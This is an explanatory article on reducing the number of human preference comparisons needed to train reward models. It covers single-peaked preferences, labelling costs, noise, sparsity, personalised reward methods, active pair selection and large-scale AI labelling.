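For the second budget, suppose an annotator ranks nine responses to one prompt, never makes a mistake and has single-peaked preferences on an axis the developer knows. The ranking then takes eight questions instead of 19. Checking that the annotator's preferences are single-peaked on that axis takes up to seven more questions, or eight if the developer repeats the question about the top two, so the check can use up more than half of the saving. The annotator has to read all nine responses with either method. Reading probably takes most of the time, so the saving in hours is proportionally smaller than the saving in questions.

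The bigger problem is that responses sampled from a language model rarely come with a known axis. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues used AI models to classify a collection of about 40 million comparisons. The models labelled about 75% of them objective, and people who checked a sample of 500 agreed with 87% of these labels. On objective comparisons, people should mostly share one standard of quality, so the only axis is the ranking the developer is trying to find.

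The subjective comparisons have no obvious axis either. Liu and colleagues say that contradictory preferences typically come from near ties between answers that differ only in style, questions with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators who want different things. Only the last suggests a shared axis, and the developer would still have to work out what the groups disagree about.

Learning the axis from the first few annotators saves few questions when each prompt has nine responses. Suppose four people rank the same responses, and the first two rankings happen to settle the axis. The first two people answer 19 questions each and the other two answer 15 each, including checks, for a total of 68. Having all four people sort the responses without using the axis would take 76. The next prompt has nine new responses, so the developer has to learn the axis again.

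### Sixteen settings and a thousand people

The third budget is the most favourable. A developer prepares sixteen versions of an answer that differ in one trait, such as length, and questions 1,000 people. Everyone has single-peaked preferences on the known axis and answers correctly.

We need a price per answer to turn the number of answers into money. Lambert puts a human preference at about $1 or more in 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55, by dividing the $60,000 or more that a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples it collected. This estimate is a rough guide to the price of a simple comparison, because it covers only labour and the workers were trying to provoke harmful replies.

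The time per comparison depends heavily on the responses. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators took an average of 57 seconds to compare chatbot responses for helpfulness, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared long responses to deliberately difficult questions, and a simple choice between two took 419 seconds.

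The table uses $1.30 and $10 as prices and 57 seconds as the time per answer.

| Goal and method | Answers | Cost at $1.30 | Cost at $10 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings by sorting | 46,000 | $59,800 | $460,000 | 728 |
| Full rankings, single-peaked, everyone checked | 29,000 | $37,700 | $290,000 | 459 |
| Full rankings, single-peaked, no checks | 15,000 | $19,500 | $150,000 | 238 |
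| Peaks without the assumption | 15,000 | $19,500 | $150,000 | 238 |
| Peaks, single-peaked, no checks | 4,000 | $5,200 | $40,000 | 63 |

At the lower price and without checks, the assumption saves $40,300 on full rankings and $14,300 on peaks. The larger saving is about 8% of a $500,000 contract, which Lambert treats as small, and it is for one trait and one prompt. If people's peaks differ between prompts, the developer has to pay for the questions again for each prompt, but the assumption saves money each time.

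The money saved could still be useful. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned small language models on human comparisons of helpfulness. The models changed little with up to 769 comparisons but improved substantially with 10,000. The 31,000 answers saved on full rankings would be enough for three datasets of that size.

Developers also pay for answers they can't use. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other odd behaviour. At that rate, a developer would have to buy about 17,800 answers to get 15,000 usable ones.

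The assumption makes more difference to the people answering than these totals suggest. At 57 seconds per question, one person takes about 44 minutes to sort sixteen versions, 14 minutes to rank them with the single-peaked method, and under four minutes to complete the peak search. At 419 seconds per question, sorting takes over five hours, the single-peaked ranking an hour and three-quarters, and the peak search 28 minutes. Few people would answer questions about one answer for five hours. The peak search also reduces reading, because it shows each person only six or seven of the sixteen versions.

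### How many people can fail to fit

If some people don't fit the axis, the developer can check every ranking and sort from scratch for anyone who fails. For m alternatives, ranking and checking takes up to 2m − 3 questions. If sorting takes S questions and a fraction α of people fail, the average cost per person is

2m − 3 + αS

This equals S, the number of questions per person when sorting is used for everyone, if α = 1 − (2m − 3)/S. Above that break-even share, the assumption adds more questions than it saves. The sorting column in the table gives the worst case for merge insertion, an efficient sorting method. With 64 alternatives, that is 303 questions, compared with a lower bound of 296.

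| Alternatives (m) | Sorting | Ranking and checking | Break-even share | Break-even share if all m − 1 checks are new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 0% | – |
| 9 | 19 | 15 | 21% | 16% |
| 16 | 46 | 29 | 37% | 35% |
| 64 | 303 | 125 | 59% | 58% |

With five or fewer alternatives, checking uses up the whole saving even if everyone's preferences are single-peaked. For longer lists, the true break-even shares are somewhat higher than the table shows. Conitzer notes that the developer can reuse a person's earlier answers when sorting, and the developer can also stop checking at the first answer that contradicts the ranking.

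Even so, the checked method would take more questions than sorting at the misfit rates found in people's political preferences. At the 48% rate in the New Haven poll before discussion, it would average 51 questions per person for sixteen settings, five more than sorting. At the rate of over 95% among Irish voters, it would take about 33 questions to rank nine alternatives, compared with 19 for sorting. Preferences about answer length may well fit the single-peaked assumption better than either, but there is no good measurement of how much better.

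Peaks are harder to check. A person's favourite has to beat all fifteen other settings, and the peak search compares it with only one or two of them. Confirming the favourite takes another 13 or 14 questions, which brings the total to 17 or 18, while finding it without the assumption takes only 15. A developer who wants to confirm every peak should therefore ignore the axis. Only a developer who trusts the assumption can cut the number of answers from 15,000 to 4,000.

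### The same budget with noisy answers

The fourth budget doesn't assume that people answer correctly. If all 1,000 people were like the reader in the earlier example of noisy answers, the 4,000-answer search would find a best setting for only about 150 of them. Asking about pairs of settings that are farther apart but have the same midpoints would raise this to about 460. Asking each of those questions five times would raise it to about 740, but would take 20,000 answers, which would cost $26,000 at $1.30 each.

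People would remember a repeated question, so the developer can instead ask about different pairs with the same midpoint. Settings 15 and 0, 14 and 1, 13 and 2, 12 and 3, and 11 and 4 all have a midpoint of 7.5. The reader gets these questions right between 65% and 79% of the time, and the majority of the five answers is right about 87% of the time. As before, this works only if preferences are symmetric about the peak.

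Noise would also increase the number of questions needed to find a favourite without the axis. The assumption might save a larger share of the questions than it would without noise, because choosing distant pairs with a useful midpoint requires knowing the axis. But 4,000 answers are not realistically enough to find 1,000 people's exact peaks.

Checking is very sensitive to noise, because a single wrong answer is enough to fail someone. Suppose a person's ranking is correct and each answer is right 80% of the time, roughly the rate implied when people repeated their comparisons after three days. The chance of passing all 14 checks on sixteen settings is 0.8^14, or 4%. The developer would then have to sort the settings for nearly everyone, including people whose preferences are single-peaked. For 90% of these people to pass, each answer would have to be right more than 99% of the time. With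 real annotators, the developer has to allow some failed checks and test whether there are more than noise would produce.

### What a wrong ranking costs

Without checks, the method returns a single-peaked ranking even for people whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Suppose nine answers are numbered from shortest to longest, and a reader who wants either a one-line answer or a full report ranks them 1, 9, 2, 8, 3, 7, 4, 6, 5. The ends-first procedure compares 1 with 9, then with 8, and so on down to 2. The reader truthfully chooses 1 every time, so the procedure returns the ranking 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The full report, the reader's second choice, comes last, and none of the reader's choices in the comparisons contradicts this ranking.

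The error grows when the developer turns the ranking into training data. Splitting it into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did with their rankings, produces 36 comparisons from the reader's eight answers. The eight comparisons the reader made are right, but 16 of the 28 the developer inferred are wrong, which is more than random guessing would get wrong on average. In an ordinary dataset, one mistaken answer produces only one mistaken comparison.

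The reward model then learns from all 36. If many readers are like this one, the model will learn that longer is always worse. Suppose its score falls by half a point with each step in length, so that the full report scores two points lower than the medium answer. Training with the standard RLHF objective and β = 1 would then divide the odds of writing a full report rather than a medium answer by 7.4, even though these readers like the medium answer least.

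*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits a learned reward into a part that tracks what people accept and a spurious part that their recorded choices happen to favour. If the relationship between the two parts changes once people start using the system, training can push the language model towards responses that score well but are no better. In one of the paper's examples, RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward predicted acceptance well in training. If the peak is estimated wrongly, a score based on distance from it could be spurious in the same way.

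When a model can't represent the preferences it is fitted to, its best fit can even reverse the direction of a preference. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, two in one group and two in another. Comparisons between the groups favour the first group on average, measured in log-odds, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores give that group a lower average reward. The preferences contain a majority cycle, so no set of scores could reproduce them. The example is artificial and concerns the Bradley–Terry assumption rather than single-peakedness.

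Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one that the language model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. If the language model cannot represent the true reward, training can reverse people's preferences or leave the model with a lower average reward than before. Adding inferred comparisons would change those weights, since they outnumber the real ones by 28 to eight in the nine-length example.

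The paper contrasts this with RLHF that uses a separate reward model, where the average reward can't fall. But its analysis assumes that the comparisons come from people's true rewards, so this result wouldn't apply to comparisons inferred from a false ranking.

The effect of a wrong ranking depends on how it is used. If a chatbot uses a wrong peak to set one user's answer length, that user gets answers that are too long or too short, but can change the setting. If the developer trains a shared reward model on wrong rankings, the errors affect everyone who uses the chatbot, and users can't see where the problem came from.

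### Deciding whether to use the assumption

A developer who wants the saving could proceed in five steps. The figures are for sixteen settings and 1,000 people, at $1.30 per answer.

1. **Fix one trait and create the versions.** Everything else about the answer should stay the same, and people should be able to perceive the order. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did something similar by instructing chatbots to use what they knew about a user conservatively, normally or aggressively. The share of people who preferred the personalised response to one written without such knowledge fell from 43% to 39% to 35%. This suggests that the three levels form a real order. It doesn't show whether individuals have peaks, because people compared each level only with the response that used no personal information. With five versions or fewer, the developer should simply sort.

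2. **Run a pilot.** Having 50 people sort all sixteen versions takes up to 2,300 answers and costs about $3,000, a small part of the possible saving. Asking some of the questions again a few days later would show how often people contradict themselves.

3. **Compare the misfit rate with the break-even share.** After allowing for noise, the developer needs fewer than 37% of people to be misfits if every ranking will be checked. A sample of 50 can easily be out by 13 percentage points, so a misfit rate below about a quarter is encouraging and one above a half rules the method out. Anything in between calls for a larger pilot.

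4. **Choose between peaks and full rankings.** Peaks are enough to personalise a setting or to find the one that wins every majority vote. A standard reward model also depends on how people rank the versions they like less, so it needs full rankings.

5. **Keep asking some unrestricted questions.** The developer could give each person two extra pairs, drawn at random from all 120, and compare the answers with the inferred ranking. This adds 2,000 answers and $2,600, whereas checking every ranking adds up to 14,000 answers and $18,200.

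The developer can't tell from the random questions which people are misfits, but can tell if there are too many. Suppose answers are right 80% of the time and the inferred rankings are correct for everyone who fits. If everyone fits, about 80% of the random answers will agree with the rankings. If a tenth of people have a valley in their preferences, like the reader who wants either one line or a full report, agreement will fall to about 77%. With 2,000 answers, that drop is about three times the standard error, so the developer would probably notice it.

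The developer should also test the finished reward model on these random answers rather than on comparisons inferred from the rankings, because a model trained on false rankings would still agree very well with other comparisons inferred from them.

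## Do other ways of cutting comparisons save more?

Single-peakedness saves no comparisons on ordinary pairs of responses, because each person compares only two at a time. Other methods save comparisons on such pairs by assuming that only a few traits matter, using other people's choices to learn about a new user, picking more informative pairs, or leaving most of the labelling to AI models. For a reward model that everyone shares, AI labelling replaces by far the most human comparisons. For one person's taste in one trait, using a known axis can still require the fewest human comparisons.

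### Only a few traits matter

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the d numbers (features) in a response's embedding. Training has to find all d weights, often thousands of them. If all but k of the weights are zero, the reward is sparse, and much of the work is finding which k features have nonzero weights.

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove how much this assumption can save. Their measure of error is the average squared mistake in the estimated difference in reward between two compared responses. With n comparisons (n is not the number of people here), the smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to:

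- d / n if every feature may matter
- k log(d/k) / n if only k features matter

The logarithm comes from a counting argument like the one for rankings. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from d is roughly k log(d/k), and each comparison gives at most one bit of information.

Trying every possible set of k features would take far too long. A practical method adds a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. This pushes many weights to exactly zero, and the developer doesn't need to know k. If the features aren't too strongly correlated, the error is at most proportional to k log d / n. Without that condition, the error bound is proportional to the square root of this quantity, so halving the error can take four times as many comparisons rather than twice.

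Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on two public preference datasets, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with 2,048 features. When they trained only the model's last layer, the penalty raised accuracy by at least 3%, and with 800 comparisons it kept about 4.5% of the features. When they trained the whole model, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.9%, perhaps because selecting features helps less when training can also change them.

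If 4.5% of 2,048 features matter, the best possible method needs about a seventh as many comparisons as it would without sparsity, and the practical method needs about a third. These ratios are rough because they leave out the constants in the bounds. It's also unclear whether so few features matter. With 3,200 comparisons, the method kept 7.5% of the features, partly because the penalty gets weaker as the data grows. The baseline had no penalty and could easily overfit with 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, so other ways of restraining the weights might have helped too.

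A sparse reward model can represent a peak that everyone shares, because squared distance from a peak needs only two features, the trait and its square. A developer who doesn't know which traits have peaks can add the square of every feature, which doubles d to 4,096. Since d is inside a logarithm, this raises the bound for two relevant features by only about 10%.

### Learning about one person from others

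When tastes differ, a developer can first learn how they vary across many people, then use a few comparisons to place each new user within that range. *PAL* does this by assuming that each person's ideal point is a weighted average of K prototypes. If the prototypes are answers of 50 and 500 words, a reader who wants 275 words is halfway between them. The model can't represent a reader who wants 1,000 words, because that is outside the range.

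*PAL* proves that the number of comparisons needed from each person grows with K instead of with the number of features. But to learn the shared part of the model, the guarantee requires a number of people proportional to the square of the number of features. For 4,096 features, that square is almost 17 million. The experiments used far fewer people, so the theorem doesn't explain their results.

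Low-rank models represent each person's preferences as a weighted sum of shared reward functions instead of an ideal point. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) restricts each person's weights to non-negative numbers that add up to one. PReF, introduced in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), allows negative weights.

The table shows how well PAL and LoRe predicted new users' choices, compared with one score for everyone.

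| Method and data | Comparisons per new user | One score for everyone | Personal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL, summaries labelled by length | 10 | 55% | 92% |
| LoRe, simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86% | 93% |
| LoRe, summaries judged by people | 50 | 64% | 67% |
| LoRe, PRISM | About 4 | 61% | 71% |

The large gain for PAL comes from artificial labels, in which the majority group always prefers the longer summary and the minority always prefers the shorter one. A questioner who knew this could identify a new user's group with one comparison. PAL needed 20 comparisons to predict new users' choices as well as existing users', although it also had to learn that length determined the choices. The first version of *PAL* used real judgements of summaries, and accuracy there barely changed with the number of prototypes (59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten).

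Strict labelling instructions may hide differences in taste. *PAL* points out that people who judged the same training pair in Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of choices between AI-generated images, agreed 94% of the time. They had been given instructions on what to look for, which may partly explain the high agreement.

LoRe's gain on real judgements of summaries was also small. Personal scores beat the shared score by six percentage points when Bose and colleagues used 100 comparisons from each existing user, but by only two points when they used 150, mostly because the shared score improved with more data. A developer might therefore do nearly as well by collecting more comparisons from existing annotators as by questioning every new user.

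The ten-point gain on PRISM is harder to believe, because it comes from only about four comparisons per person. Eldagla and colleagues found that personal terms didn't improve predictions on PRISM, and that LoRe overfitted on Community Alignment. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) also cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which unpersonalised methods often matched or beat personalised ones.

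PReF has the most direct test with people. Shenfeld and colleagues first learned the shared functions from 84 simulated users, each with two preferences, such as wanting concise answers. They then asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers chose a personalised answer over GPT-4o's ordinary one 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The study didn't include answers adjusted to the average volunteer's taste, so some of those wins may come from changes that nearly everyone liked.

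PReF learns its shared functions from pairs that several people have judged. Few datasets contain such pairs, so Shenfeld and colleagues relied heavily on language models to simulate users. In one such test, after 20 comparisons per user, PReF's answers beat the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 61% for PAL's. But each simulated user wanted either more of a trait or less of it, which suits weighted sums better than ideal points. A test with people who prefer a moderate amount of a trait would be fairer to PAL.

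Users can also describe what they want, which takes no comparisons. In a test based on PRISM with AI judges, answers that followed users' written instructions beat unpersonalised ones 62% of the time. PReF reached 77% after five comparisons and 80% after ten.

### When other people's choices help

Kang assumes rewards of the kind used in LoRe and PReF and asks when a learner can rely on other people's choices. The theory covers a system that keeps learning as people use it. The system's regret is the total reward users lose when it doesn't recommend their favourite response.

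Regret stays below a fixed limit if users' weights vary enough to reveal every difference in the shared functions that could change somebody's favourite. Otherwise, it grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For example, if every user weighs humour and accuracy in the same proportion, their choices show how good the combination is, but not how good each is separately.

With squared distances, two people with different peaks on one axis are enough to separate the trait from its square, which satisfies a sufficient condition that Kang gives.

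The theory also requires each user's favourite to beat every other response by some minimum margin. Neighbouring settings near a peak may be too close for that, and two of them tied for best in the earlier sixteen-setting example. A limit on regret also doesn't mean that a system needs few comparisons. Kang's main simulation used 400,000 comparisons for ten users. Kang's guarantee for learning from a fixed dataset doesn't list diversity as a condition, so the diversity result matters mainly for systems that keep learning from their users.

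### Choosing more informative pairs

A comparison adds little to a reward model's training if the model can already predict the answer. If the model correctly gives one response a 95% chance of winning, the answer carries only 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for an even chance. But a model may predict an even chance either because it has too little data to predict which response people prefer, or because the data show that people find the two equally good. A good selection method chooses pairs of the first kind, since more comparisons of the second kind add little information about the reward.

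After each answer from a user, PReF finds the combination of shared functions whose weight for that user is most uncertain, then generates two responses that differ strongly in that combination. In tests with simulated users, 15 comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, a reduction of over 60%. This figure applies after the developer has learned the shared functions.

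Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, choose pairs for a reward model that everyone shares. They estimate how much the weights in the model's last layer could change and still fit the recorded choices well. For each prompt, their method generates several responses, draws one plausible set of weights and picks the response that scores highest. It then pairs this response with another strong one, or with one it has an especially uncertain chance of beating. A setting controls the balance between these two criteria.

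They tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with another AI model in place of human annotators.

| Comparisons | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, best setting | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 56.1% | 59.7% | 3 |
| 3,500 | 54.9% | 63.5% | 1 |

Chosen pairs gave higher accuracy than random pairs at every setting tested, but the results are too noisy to estimate how many comparisons the method saves. Random pairs did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400, and the larger test had only one run. The best setting also changed between the two tests, so a developer who had to choose a setting beforehand might gain less.

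Selecting pairs can also make performance worse. Cercola and colleagues note that this happened on some tasks in the 2017 work that introduced RLHF, which chose pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

The paper's own method is fairly practical for a labelling contract because it updates the reward model after every 200 comparisons. Collecting 1,400 comparisons would take seven batches, close to the six weekly batches in the contracts Lambert describes.

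### Letting AI models do most of the labelling

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues used human judgements to guide AI labelling on a much larger scale. The first of two stages included all the pairs that people had originally labelled and grew to about a million pairs. Annotators checked some of these with search engines and other tools, and AI models labelled others after seeing similar examples that people had verified.

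The first stage ran for eight rounds. In each round, Liu and colleagues tested the current reward model on human-verified pairs and looked for similar new pairs: eight for each pair the model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Like adaptive questioning, this concentrates labelling where the model is weakest.

In the second stage, AI models and reward models labelled and filtered the remaining pairs without human annotation. The final training set had 26 million pairs, so at least 25 million needed no human judgement. Human judgements for those pairs would have cost about $32 million at $1.30 each. This stage replaced far more human labour than an axis could, but the $32 million isn't a realistic saving because no developer would have bought that many judgements.

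The resulting reward models were also good. One with 8 billion parameters averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion, averaged 73.8%. The improvement was larger for correctness than for human preferences. The new model scored 75.1% on a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers, compared with 64.4% for the best earlier open model, and 70.6% on a benchmark of real human preferences, compared with 64.2%.

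AI labelling is less suitable for comparisons that depend on personal taste. AI models working alone were less accurate on subjective comparisons than on objective ones, and an AI judge can't predict how long an answer a particular reader wants without information about that reader. Any bias that AI judges share also affects the whole dataset, and more AI labels won't remove it.

### Combining these methods with an axis

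The table compares the savings. The single-peaked figures are the earlier worst-case counts for sixteen settings, with correct answers.

| Method | Main assumption | Saving | Can it use a single-peaked axis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-peaked axis | Everyone fits a known axis | 15 comparisons instead of 46 for a ranking, 4 instead of 15 for a peak | – |
| Sparsity | Only k of d features matter | Comparisons grow with k log d instead of d | Yes, by including each trait's square |
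| PAL | Ideals are mixtures of K prototypes | Comparisons per person grow with K, and 20 were enough in one test | Yes, with two prototypes |
| LoRe and PReF | A few reward functions describe everyone | About 4 to 50 comparisons per new user in tests | Yes, with two reward functions |
| Chosen pairs | The model can tell what it doesn't know | 15 comparisons instead of more than 40 for PReF | Yes, to choose each question |
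| AI labelling | AI judges share people's preferences | No human judgement for at least 25 of 26 million pairs | Partly, to put the responses in order |

PAL and the low-rank models can find an axis that the developer doesn't know. Suppose responses have positions t from 0 to 1. One shared function, −t², favours responses near 0, and the other, −(1 − t)², favours responses near 1. A person who gives them weights of 1 − p and p has the reward

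−(1 − p)t² − p(1 − t)² = −(t − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term is the same for every response, so this person ranks responses by their distance from p. Once a method has learned the two functions from other people, it only needs to find p for each new user. This works only if peaks are symmetric and the training data includes enough people with different ideals.

Knowing where other people's peaks fall can also shorten the search on a known axis. Suppose there are sixteen settings, and 80% of earlier users had peaks spread evenly over the middle four, with the rest spread evenly over the other twelve. Searching the popular settings first takes about 3.1 comparisons on average instead of four, but someone with an unusual peak may need six.

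An AI model could supply an axis when nobody has measured the trait. For example, it could order six draft replies from least to most apologetic, and each person would then need at most three comparisons to find their favourite, instead of five. If people saw the order differently, some of their preferences would not be single-peaked along that axis, so the developer would still need a pilot in which people rank all six drafts to check for this.
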